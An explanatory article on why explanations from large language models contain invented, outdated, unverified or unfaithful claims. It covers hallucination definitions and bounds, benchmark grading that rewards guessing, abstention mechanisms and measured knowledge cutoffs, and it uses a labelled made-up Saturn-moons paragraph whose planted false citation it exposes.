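# Factual reliability of explanations generated by large AI models

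## What can be false in an explanation written by a large model

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and used for many tasks. Most of the foundation models that people ask for explanations are language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Users ask them how vaccines work, why a proof holds, or why a film service keeps suggesting thrillers. The answers usually read well, but parts of them may be false, and different kinds of error can require quite different checks.

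In pretraining, the first of two broad stages of training, the model processes a huge body of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. The usual penalty for a single prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A p of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a p of 0.01 gives about 4.6. This formula doesn't measure whether the text is true, so training rewards the model for predicting the wording of an old web page as well as that of a current one. The parameters still come to hold a great deal of true information, because learning a fact helps the model predict text about it.

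In later training, people or automated graders compare and score the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. This stage turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions. It rewards accuracy only as far as the graders can recognise it, and it can teach the model to guess when it should abstain.

A model trained this way can write an explanation from stored knowledge, meaning what it can state from its parameters alone. It has no record linking each statement to a source document, and it produces an author's name or a year the same way it produces the rest of the sentence, one token after another. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *HalluLens*, a set of tests for hallucination, that most requests now consist of an instruction with no source text. Errors are then hard to check because the passage that would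 settle the matter could be anywhere in the training data. Many products add retrieval, which fetches documents for the model to use, but the model can still fill gaps in those documents from stored knowledge.

### Three uses of an explanation

When a model explains something in the world, such as why the sea is salty, it draws its facts from stored knowledge or retrieved documents. The explanation is false where it doesn't match the world.

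Some explanations say why an answer is right, such as why option C is correct or why a diagnosis fits the symptoms. They take some facts from the question, such as the figures in a problem or a patient's test results, and others from the model's stored knowledge, and must connect them with steps of reasoning. The answer often comes before the explanation, so the model can choose reasons that fit it. If the explanation also claims to describe how the model reached the answer, a reader has to check both whether the reasons are true and whether they played any part in producing the answer.

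A model may also explain another system's decision, such as a credit score or a film recommendation. It has the inputs, rules and records behind that decision only if somebody supplies them. Without them, according to Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025) in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*, the model writes a plausible story to fit the output, which researchers in recommender systems call a "justification". When a language model makes the recommendation itself, Maes and colleagues think it debatable whether it can give a true account of how it did so.

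### Four faults

An invented fact has nothing behind it: a book that nobody wrote, a court case that never took place, a measurement that nobody made.

An explanation can include a fact that was once true but is now outdated. Facts can become outdated over decades or within a week. On 11 March 2025 the International Astronomical Union, which officially recognises moons, accepted 128 new moons of Saturn. By 17 March the official credit for 21 of them had moved to a different team, whose members had observed the same objects from 2004 onwards and then lost track of them, according to the University of British Columbia's release *Saturn still reigns supreme as moon king with 128 new moons* (2025).

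An unverified fact may well be true, but nobody has established it, so the explanation is wrong to present it as settled. Often the source included a "probably" or a "we suggest" that the explanation omits. Unlike an invented fact, an unverified one can be traced through a search to real people who hold the view.

An unfaithful account misreports what it claims to describe, whether that is a source, another system or a line of reasoning. Faithfulness differs from factual accuracy, which is agreement with the world as it is now. Maes and colleagues base their analysis of recommender explanations on this distinction. They call an explanation broadly truthful only if it avoids falsehoods and represents the system's workings properly, without misleading the user about them. It may leave out detail, so a simplified account can still be faithful.

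Maes and colleagues illustrate the difference between factual errors and unfaithfulness with two hypothetical film recommendations. In the first, a service tells a user that it recommended *The Bourne Identity* because it is an action film with a spy for a hero, like the James Bond and *Mission: Impossible* films that the user enjoys. Every statement about the films is true, but the explanation is unfaithful. The service uses collaborative filtering, so it picked the film because people with similar tastes liked it, without considering the plot. In the second, a service that does compare the content of films recommends *The Bourne Identity* to a *Casino Royale* fan "because it is also in Paris". Maes and colleagues class this as a factual error, but they also comment that the system misidentified what drove the recommendation, so the explanation looks unfaithful as well.

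An explanation can also be faithful but false. Cool Cosmos' *How many moons does Saturn have?*, a page on a Caltech website, gives the number as 62. A model that retrieves the page and reports 62 represents its source accurately, but its answer is more than 200 too low. The same can happen when an explanation describes a system's decision. If a film service mislabels a tragedy as a comedy and recommends it for that reason, a faithful explanation of the recommendation will repeat the wrong label.

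### The example of Saturn's moons

The paragraph below is a made-up example of how a chatbot might explain why Saturn has more known moons than Jupiter. It contains eight claims. A claim is the smallest statement that someone can check as true or false on its own.

> Saturn has 145 known moons, more than Jupiter. Most are small irregular moons on distant, tilted orbits. Astronomers find objects this faint by combining many images of the same patch of sky. They estimate that Saturn has about three times as many irregular moons as Jupiter, counting those at least roughly three kilometres wide. The surplus exists because a collision shattered a mid-sized moon of Saturn 100 million years ago. Halvorsen and Pike confirmed this in their 2022 paper "A Shattered Moon and the Saturnian Satellite Excess".

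| Claim | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Saturn has 145 known moons | Outdated |
| Saturn has more known moons than Jupiter | True |
| Most of Saturn's moons are small irregular moons | True |
| These moons travel on distant, tilted orbits | True |
| Astronomers find them by combining many images | True |
| Down to about 3 km, Saturn has an estimated three times as many irregular moons as Jupiter | True as an estimate |
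| The surplus exists because a collision shattered a mid-sized moon 100 million years ago | Unverified, stated as fact |
| Halvorsen and Pike confirmed this in a 2022 paper | Invented |

*Six Moons of Saturn* (Bonnell, Chirenti and colleagues, 2026), an entry in NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day, lists 293 moons for Saturn and 115 for Jupiter as of June 2026. The figure for Jupiter matches the one in *Planetary Satellite Discovery Circumstances*, a table by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory of the moons that the International Astronomical Union recognises. Bonnell and colleagues also confirm the claims about small irregular moons and tilted orbits.

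The figure of 145 was correct in May 2023, but this sort of fact can change quickly. Early in 2023, Jupiter gained 12 moons and took the lead with 95, against 83 for Saturn, as Smithsonian magazine's *Saturn May Have Just Won the ‘Moon Race’ With 62 More Discovered* recounts. Astronomers then announced 62 more around Saturn, which brought its total to 145, and the 128 announced in March 2025 raised it to 274. Cooper's *Astronomers keep finding new moons of Jupiter and Saturn* gives 285 for Saturn and 101 for Jupiter as of March 2026, and both planets have gained more since. Someone who relies on the May 2023 figures will still name the right planet, but will think Saturn has about one and a half times as many known moons as Jupiter, when it has two and a half times as many. A model whose training data stopped in the early spring of 2023 would put Jupiter ahead, and could explain why just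 as fluently.

The claim about relative numbers comes from *Evidence for a Recent Collision in Saturn's Irregular Moon Population*, which reports a search of the sky on each side of Saturn that detected 120 objects moving with the planet. The astronomers extrapolated from the detections that allowed them to correct for missed objects, and estimated that Saturn has 150 ± 30 moons at least 2.8 kilometres in diameter, roughly three times as many as Jupiter has in that size range. This claim also rests on an extrapolation, but it passes because the paragraph presents it as an estimate.

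The chatbot-style paragraph presents the collision as an event with a date, but UBC's releases only suggest it. *Saturn Re-takes the Moon Crown* says irregular moons are "thought to be" objects that the planet captured long ago. The argument for a later break-up is that Saturn has very many small moons compared with large ones. Fragments that had circled for much longer than 100 million years would have kept hitting one another, leaving fewer small ones, so the collision was probably more recent. Many of the moons announced in 2025 also cluster near one subgroup of orbits, which looks like the site of the break-up. This is a respectable argument, and the people who make it word it with care. In *Saturn now leads moon race with 62 newly discovered moons*, the team "has suggested" a disruption within the last 100 million years, and in 2025 UBC still called a collision likely. The chatbot-style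 paragraph also uses the collision to explain Saturn's lead over Jupiter, while the releases use it to explain why small moons so outnumber large ones at Saturn.

Halvorsen and Pike do not exist, and neither does their paper. Suppose the paragraph had instead cited *Evidence for a Recent Collision*, a real paper, as having confirmed the collision. A reader who looked it up would find a paper on the right subject, but the citation would still be unfaithful, because the paper only presents evidence for the collision. Even if astronomers later confirmed the collision, making the claim about Saturn true, the paragraph's description of the paper would still be wrong.

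### Two meanings of "hallucination"

Researchers call errors of this kind hallucinations, but they disagree on what the term covers. Bang and colleagues define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with either the training data (extrinsic) or the material in the user's request (intrinsic). They treat factuality as a separate property, which a checker measures against established sources outside the model. A statement can therefore be false without being a hallucination, if the training data contained the same falsehood, and a hallucination can happen to be true. Controversial statements do not count as hallucinations if the training data holds some evidence for them.

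*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) instead starts from falsehood, describing hallucination as "plausible yet nonfactual content". It also gives a formal definition from an earlier paper, *Hallucination is Inevitable*. Let f be a function that gives the one correct output for every input, and let h be the model. The model hallucinates if, however long it is trained, h(s) ≠ f(s) for some input s. For any computable model, one can construct an f that disagrees with it at infinitely many inputs, so no such model is free of hallucination under this definition. The theorem is weaker than it sounds because it does not give the rate of errors on questions that people ask, and because the definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination wherever f has an answer.

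The two definitions classify some claims in the Saturn paragraph differently. Both count the invented paper as a hallucination. The count of 145 is false, so it is a hallucination under Cossio's description. But a model that learned the number from pages written in 2023 has reproduced its training data correctly, so Bang and colleagues would call it only a failure of factuality. They would also accept the claim about the collision, since real evidence for it exists, while a definition based on falsehood cannot classify that claim until somebody finds out whether the collision happened.

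The narrower definition is useful to developers because different kinds of error need different remedies. Training a model to decline when it is uncertain reduces hallucination as Bang and colleagues define it but adds no knowledge, whereas supplying fresh documents can correct an outdated count. A reader of the finished explanation cannot see the training data and is misled by either kind of error. Hallucination here therefore means a plausible statement that is false or unsupported but presented as if it were known. All three planted claims fit this definition, including the collision, which the paragraph states with unsupported certainty.

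### Why a false reason matters when the conclusion is right

Someone who only wants to know which planet has more known moons gets the right answer from the Saturn paragraph despite its errors. The errors still matter because people mostly ask for explanations in order to use them again, and a reason can be applied to more questions than the answer it came with.

A simpler explanation would be that Saturn has more known moons than Jupiter because it is heavier and its gravity has captured more of them. The conclusion is right, but the reason is false, since Jupiter is much heavier. A reader who doesn't notice the error is left with the rule that heavier planets have more known moons. By that rule, Neptune should have more than Uranus because it has the greater mass, but Cooper gives Uranus 28 moons and Neptune 16.

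The collision story can mislead in the same way even if it turns out to be true. The number of known moons depends partly on what telescopes can detect, and the paragraph hints at this only in its remark about combining images. Uranus and Neptune are farther away than Saturn, and their small moons are fainter. Edward Ashton, who led the search that UBC reported in 2025, doubts that current technology can do much better around any of the three planets than astronomers have done already. A reader who takes collisions as the settled reason for a large count may look at the short lists for Uranus and Neptune and conclude that little broke apart there.

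When a model explains another system, users usually apply the explanation to their next decision. For example, a viewer who believes that a film service recommends films with similar plots may mark down one spy film to stop getting others. If the service actually bases its recommendations on what similar viewers watch, and those viewers keep watching spy films, the viewer may get more of them, even though none of the service's information about the films was false.

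## Judging which facts the model is likely to invent

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, an OpenAI computer scientist in their group, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining produces such answers and that the usual way of grading models discourages developers from training models to stop giving them. *Nature* published a revised version as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Readers of explanations can use the argument to predict which kinds of claim a model will tend to invent.

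### Why pretraining leads to invented facts

A model can learn from its training text that a birthday consists of a day and a month, because many sentences follow that pattern, but no pattern connects a person's name with the date. If the training data never gave the date, the model must still assign probabilities to whatever follows "Adam Kalai was born on", and real text nearly always continues with a date. Training therefore penalizes the model less for spreading the probability over all 365 dates than for putting it on "I don't know". When the model generates text, it produces one of those dates.

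Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by comparing generation with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Half of their test for that task consists of valid statements drawn from the same distribution as the training data, which they assume to be free of errors. The other half consists of plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take the test. It counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. A model that misjudges many statements must also generate many errors:

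error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures a weak form of miscalibration. δ is the difference between the total probability that the model assigns to the statements it accepts and their total probability in real text.

The birthday of one person whose date never appeared in training illustrates the bound. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. The model gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, and so rejects them all. The correct date makes up half the test, so wrongly rejecting it gives a misjudgement rate of 50%. Because the model accepts nothing, δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%. A model that had learned the date and gave it all the probability would misjudge nothing, and the bound would drop below zero,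 which would allow an error rate of zero.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model assigned too much or too little total probability to the accepted statements, scaling their probabilities down or up together would reduce the training penalty, and the training algorithm is designed to make changes that reduce it.

### Estimating the share of missing facts

Nobody can list the facts that a huge training set lacks, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates their share from the number of facts that appear exactly once. If many items in a sample appear only once, the next item is quite likely to be new.

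Suppose the training data contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are the only statement about that person's birthday. Turing's method then estimates that about 20% of further birthday statements from the same sources would be about people whose birthdays aren't in the training data. A calibrated model guesses those dates and gets about one in 365 right, so it will be wrong on nearly 20% of birthdays overall.

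Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this that holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this formula, s is the share of training examples whose question no other example answers, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates and N at 100 million, the second term subtracts about half a percentage point and the third about 1.5. By this formula, a perfectly calibrated model must get at least about 18% of birthdays wrong. The paper's own birthday example leaves out the correction terms and gives 20%. With only a million birthday statements, the third term grows to nearly 12 points, and the minimum error rate falls below 8%. The paper also describes a calibrated algorithm whose error rate stays at about s, so a much higher bound could not hold for models in general.

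The model may have memorised every birthday that appears only once in its training data, since the theorem uses these birthdays only to estimate how many others are missing. The 20% is a share of statements, not of people, so a celebrity whose birthday appears on a thousand pages counts a thousand times. The theorem assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training data mentions them, so someone who asks mostly about obscure people should expect more errors.

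For country capitals, s (the share of facts that appear only once in the training data) is practically zero, so the bound sets no meaningful minimum on the hallucination rate, and models rarely get capitals wrong. By contrast, dates from obituaries and details from the minutes of town meetings may appear on only one page. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) ran controlled simulations and found that the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about zero as s grew.

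### The assumptions, and how a model can escape the bound

The bound on once-seen facts extends a 2023 theorem from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The theorem covers a simpler setting, in which a model trained on true statements produces statements of its own, without being asked questions or having the option to abstain. In that setting, the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts missing from the training data, minus the model's miscalibration and a small correction.

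Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, set out the assumptions behind this result. True statements must be rare among plausible ones, and all statements missing from the training data must be equally likely to be true, given that data. The second assumption suits birthdays but not arithmetic. A model can correctly write 417 + 268 = 685 even if no page ever contained that sum, because addition follows a pattern that it can learn. Much of an explanation's account of causes and mechanisms also follows from general patterns, so the theorem applies mainly to the arbitrary details attached to that account.

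Under the same assumptions, Das and Srivastava also prove that any model that puts probability on statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone does not remove the problem. Miscalibration should therefore help only if it leads the model to stay closer to what it has seen. This may explain how Miao and Kearns halved hallucination in some of their simulations by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total.

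The other way for a model to avoid hallucinating is to abstain. In the one-birthday example, "I don't know" counts as valid, but real text gives a date there. A model that always answers "I don't know" therefore puts all its probability on a statement that has none in real text, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which never hallucinates because it responds "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had pretraining but no later training.

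OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, distinguishes accuracy from hallucination. Accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions cannot be answered, but a model can avoid hallucinating on them by abstaining. The proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable* does not contradict this, because it counts abstaining on an answerable question as a hallucination.

### Why later training leaves guessing in place

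Later training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues think that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, discourage abstaining. They found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI grader to score answers out of ten. Under the grading instructions, an abstention might earn 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors earns 5 or 6.

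If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1−t) points for each error. "I don't know" still scores zero. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, an error loses 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints this as 2).

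| Chance of being right | Expected score, right/wrong grading | Expected score, 3 points off per error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.3 | −1.8 |
| 60% | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| 75% | +0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.9 | +0.6 |

A model that is 60% likely to be right should therefore guess under the usual grading and abstain under the proposed rule.

The choice of grading can change which model ranks higher, as it does for two OpenAI models from 2025. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. If only correct answers count, o4-mini ranks higher, although it made nearly four times as many errors. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −5.

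Kalai and colleagues also tested whether a simple remedy would look worthwhile to a developer. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice, and replaced the answer with an abstention when the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also removed some correct answers, so all four models lost accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61%. When the scoring deducted one point per error, the remedy raised all four models' scores.

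The evidence for the rest of the argument is weaker. The mathematics shows that right/wrong grading rewards guessing, but not how strongly developers respond to that reward. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the questions even though this lowered its accuracy, so at least one developer was willing to accept a lower score. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that an unreleased Google model had the lowest hallucination rate on the AA-Omniscience benchmark among models that answered at least 45% of its questions correctly. Developers can evidently make progress before the main benchmarks change.

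Telling a model the rule does not ensure that the model will follow it, either. Kalai and colleagues also told the four models that abstaining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer, which creates the same incentive as deducting 3 or 9 points per error. Without the double-answer check, all four scored below zero under those penalties, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question. This suggests that adding "answer only if you are sure" to a request gives a reader limited protection.

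Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations but argues that they would spoil the experience of using a chatbot. GPT-5-mini's results give some idea of how serious this problem would be, though SimpleQA is much harder than a typical conversation. The objection is weaker for explanations than for single questions, because a model can leave out a doubtful date and still explain the mechanism.

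### Errors on facts that the model can state elsewhere

The theorems concern facts that the training data lacks. Models also make mistakes about facts that they state correctly at other times. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test that measures the share of easy questions a model gets right every time. The best model scored 92.4% in December 2026, so even that model was inconsistent on roughly one easy question in thirteen.

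Cossio attributes some errors of this kind to extraction failures, in which the network's later layers don't pick out the right detail about a subject. He separates these from errors where the network's knowledge of the subject is deficient. A reader can't tell the two apart from a single answer, but an extraction failure may disappear if the reader rewords the question.

A model may also handle a task badly because of how it represents text. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before answering, spelled the word out and counted reliably. Kalai and colleagues class the error as the result of a poor model, and no fact was missing from the training data.

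Kalai and colleagues' bound on facts that appear only once in the training data does not predict invented references. Academics publicise their work, so a paper's title tends to appear on a personal page, in a CV and in other papers' reference lists. Few references should therefore appear only once, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database filled from the same training data.

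When asked about Kalai's doctoral dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama all gave a false title and a false year. DeepSeek also wrongly placed the dissertation at Harvard, and Llama at MIT. ChatGPT named the right university and was off by one year. Its title was wrong but mentioned online algorithms and machine learning, which are Kalai's subjects. ChatGPT was therefore close on details that could be guessed from a general picture of his career, but it did not produce the exact wording of the title.

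### Common facts that crowd out rare ones

A model can replace a rare fact with a more common one even when the rare fact was in its training data. Researchers call this knowledge overshadowing. Suppose someone asks who finished second in a famous race to a discovery, and the training data mentions the winner a thousand times as often. The model may answer with the winner's name, even if it can name the runner-up when asked more directly.

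*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports a regular relationship between such errors and the popularity of the competing fact. If P is how common the dominant fact is relative to the rare one, the hallucination rate follows

R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

where α and P_c are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in relative popularity therefore adds about the same amount to the error rate. The same form holds for the relative length of the dominant knowledge and, perhaps surprisingly, for model size.

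Unlike the birthday problem, crowding affects exceptions, runners-up and less famous namesakes. The model usually substitutes a real fact about something else, so a reader who checks only whether the named person exists will not catch the error.

### Fine-tuning on new facts

Companies often adapt a model to their own field by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. If those examples contain facts that were absent from the pretraining data, fine-tuning can make the model less reliable on other subjects. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied the share of such examples in a question-answering exercise without source documents. The models learned examples with new facts much more slowly than examples consistent with their existing knowledge. As they eventually learned the new facts,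 their tendency to hallucinate increased linearly.

One common conjecture is that these examples, which pair unfamiliar questions with confident answers, train the model to state things for which it has no basis. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises two later findings that fit this. The first is that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions with responses that resemble those in the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. The second is that newly learned names become more probable in contexts where they don't belong.

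So a model fine-tuned on a company's product manuals may invent more about other products than the original model did. The experiments date from 2024 and covered one way of adding facts, so they don't show that every specialised model has this fault. But they give a buyer good reason to test the fine-tuned version separately.

### When a model recognises a name but lacks the facts

Studies of models' internal activity suggest how a model comes to answer when it should abstain. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into simpler components, and found components that respond to whether the model recognises an athlete, a film or another named thing. Adjusting these components one way made the model refuse questions about subjects it could recall, and adjusting them the other way made it invent details about unknown subjects that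 it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The components therefore help to cause the behaviour.

Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a related mechanism in one of its models. A circuit for declining to answer is active by default, and a signal that responds to familiar names switches it off. If the name is familiar but the model lacks the particular fact, the signal can still switch the circuit off, and the model makes up an answer. On this account, the model is more likely to invent facts about a half-familiar name than about a completely unknown one. For example, it may invent details of an obscure paper by a famous scientist.

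Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. Just before a model generated its first token, they took its score for the most likely token that begins an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely token that begins an abstention. For a randomly chosen pair of questions, one answerable and one not, the difference was larger for the answerable one about 81% of the time, so the models carried information about which questions they could answer. Even so, they favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% to 41%.

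Nguyen and colleagues traced the preference for answering over abstaining to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of the components they examined. Components in the earlier layers build up this preference, and later ones counteract it, often too weakly. A small classifier that used the activity of these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often. Nguyen and colleagues therefore regard hallucination as a failure of control rather than of knowledge. That description fits their test questions, which had no definite answer or lacked the necessary context, better than it fits questions about an obscure person's birthday. It still suggests that developers could reduce invention without teaching the model new facts.

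### Ranking claims by risk

The ranking below is inferred from these causes, not measured. It assumes that the model answers from stored knowledge, without retrieval.

| Risk of invention | Type of claim | Main cause | When the risk is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | References: papers, court cases, page numbers, exact quotations | The network stores exact wording poorly, and a familiar author's name can suppress abstention | The work is very famous |
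| High | Exact dates and measurements for little-known subjects | No pattern predicts them, and few or no pages state them | Many pages repeat the figure, as with Einstein's birthday |
| High | Names of people in minor roles | Few mentions, and a more famous name can crowd out the right one | The person is the main subject of many pages |
| Medium | Numbers that the model must count or calculate | Tokens suit counting badly, and the model may skip steps | The model writes out the steps or uses a calculator |
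| Medium | Exceptions to a familiar rule or mechanism | The common case crowds out the exception | The question names the exception directly |
| Lowest | Well-known mechanisms | Many pages explain them in different words, and the parts follow from one another | Already low, except where a popular misconception exists |

References rank first partly because of the consequences when nobody checks them. Voss reports that one public tracker's count of US court cases with citations invented by AI had reached 1,598 by June 2026, compared with about 200 in mid-2025. One court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 after they submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. Many more lawyers may now use AI models, so the increase doesn't show that the models have become worse at citing cases.

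For a claim that fits none of the rows, it helps to ask whether someone with a good general education in the subject could work it out or would have to look it up. If they would have to look it up, the risk is generally higher when fewer pages are likely to state the claim. Fine-tuning on new facts can raise the risk in every row.

In the paragraph about Saturn's moons, a reader using the ranking would first check the paper attributed to Halvorsen and Pike, which is the only outright invention. The reader would then check the figures, including the three-kilometre limit and the date of 100 million years ago, which are specific enough to need a source. The reader can leave the method of combining many images until last, because astronomers use it widely and many pages describe it. The ranking is less helpful for the outdated count of 145 moons, which a model could reproduce without guessing.

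## Finding facts that are out of date or were never verified

Training rewards a model for predicting old pages as much as new ones, so its answer about a fact that has changed depends largely on how much of the training text gives each version.

Suppose a company had one chief executive for 60 months and has had another for the last three months before the training data ends. If the press names the chief executive equally often every month, 60/63 of the mentions, or about 95%, name the former one. A model that predicts undated text well would give the former executive roughly that share of the probability. If the handover had come a year before the cutoff, the share would still be 83%. In the three-month case, doubling the coverage of the new executive would lower it only to 91%. The actual share is often higher, because websites keep copying old text after a fact has changed.

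*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) reported this kind of averaging in a model trained on several years of text without dates. The model often named whoever had been more prominent over the whole period. It did well on facts that had held for a long time and worse on those that had lasted less than five years.

### Announced and effective cutoffs

Developers often announce a single knowledge cutoff for a model. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the "effective cutoff", defined separately for each source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that best matches what the model learned.

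"Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" estimates a model's effective cutoff, the month whose Wikipedia text the model predicts best. The paper uses monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measures each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is e raised to the average training penalty per token, so a lower figure means better prediction. RedPajama's perplexity was lowest on versions from around mid-2019, even though its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in that data came from before 2023, because new web crawls pick up many old copies and the filters that remove duplicates miss copies with small differences, sometimes only in the spacing.

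This method requires access to a model's probabilities, which many commercial products don't provide. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) instead asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and used an algorithm to find dates after which the average score fell sharply. The paper lists an announced cutoff of July 2024 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but places the drop in September 2023. The model still attempted about two-thirds of the questions about later events.

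Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024, which Pęzik and colleagues think may reflect separate stages of training. This looks doubtful for the first drop, since at least ten other models, most from other developers, also had one in the second half of February 2023. A simpler explanation could be a change in the questions or in web data that the developers share.

The most recent measurements, in finance, come from *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026). It has 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, all about facts that first became public around that month. The researchers fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a curve that starts at a high level, declines steadily and ends at a low level.

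| Model | Announced cutoff | Last month at the high level | First month at the low level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | November 2025 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 2025 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | January 2025 | February 2025 |

Li and colleagues compare announced cutoffs with the last column and conclude that OpenAI's dates are conservative and Anthropic's are accurate. But most of the drop in a model's accuracy has already happened by the low month. Haiku 5.5's accuracy had been falling for eight months before its announced cutoff, so a reader who relies on it for everything up to June 2026 will trust it too much. The low months are also imprecise. When Li and colleagues resampled the questions, the low month for Haiku 4.5 ranged from July 2024 to April 2025.

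The cutoff also differs by subject. Haiku 5.5 reached its low level in March 2026 for market price movements, June for industries and supply chains, and August for economic policy, although August is close to the end of the test period. Google gives a cutoff of March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash but warns that the model's knowledge of some fields stops in January 2025.

Models' medical knowledge may have no clear cutoff. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy declined roughly linearly as guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at the announced cutoff date. They suggest that older guidelines have had more time to collect citations. A model may therefore be less accurate about a guideline published a year before its cutoff, even if that guideline is in its training data.

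### A model has no clock

A model's parameters don't change after training, so its knowledge gets out of date. To work out how old that knowledge is, the model would need today's date and its own training cutoff. The product may supply the date, but models are often wrong about the cutoff. When Pęzik and colleagues asked models for their cutoffs, gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, two years before its measured cutoff, and Grok 4 gave a date about a year too early.

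A model may know that a fact has changed and still not apply the change unless the question mentions it. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) asked 67 models which province various wards belonged to. At least 20 had learned about the reform, since they gave the new province for at least half of the affected wards when the question mentioned it. When the question didn't mention it, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time.

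Starting the question with "as of" and a recent month was often enough to get the new answer. Six models then got every affected ward right, though Claude Haiku 5.5 got only 20% right. It also mattered where the date appeared. When Phan and Nguyen put today's date in the system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives a model before the user's question), 10 of 12 models with reasoning off still gave only the old province in 68–100% of answers. With reasoning on and the date in the question, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone.

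Six models also had access to a tool for looking up the date, again with reasoning off. Five never used it. The sixth, GPT-6 Luna, used it for 29% of the questions but still gave the old province every time.

Some of these questions named a district that the reform had abolished, so a model might reasonably have given the old province, but that can't explain all the outdated answers. When asked about wards by their current names, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of those whose names had also existed before the reform. Adding a date also made Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 about 20 percentage points less accurate on wards whose province hadn't changed.

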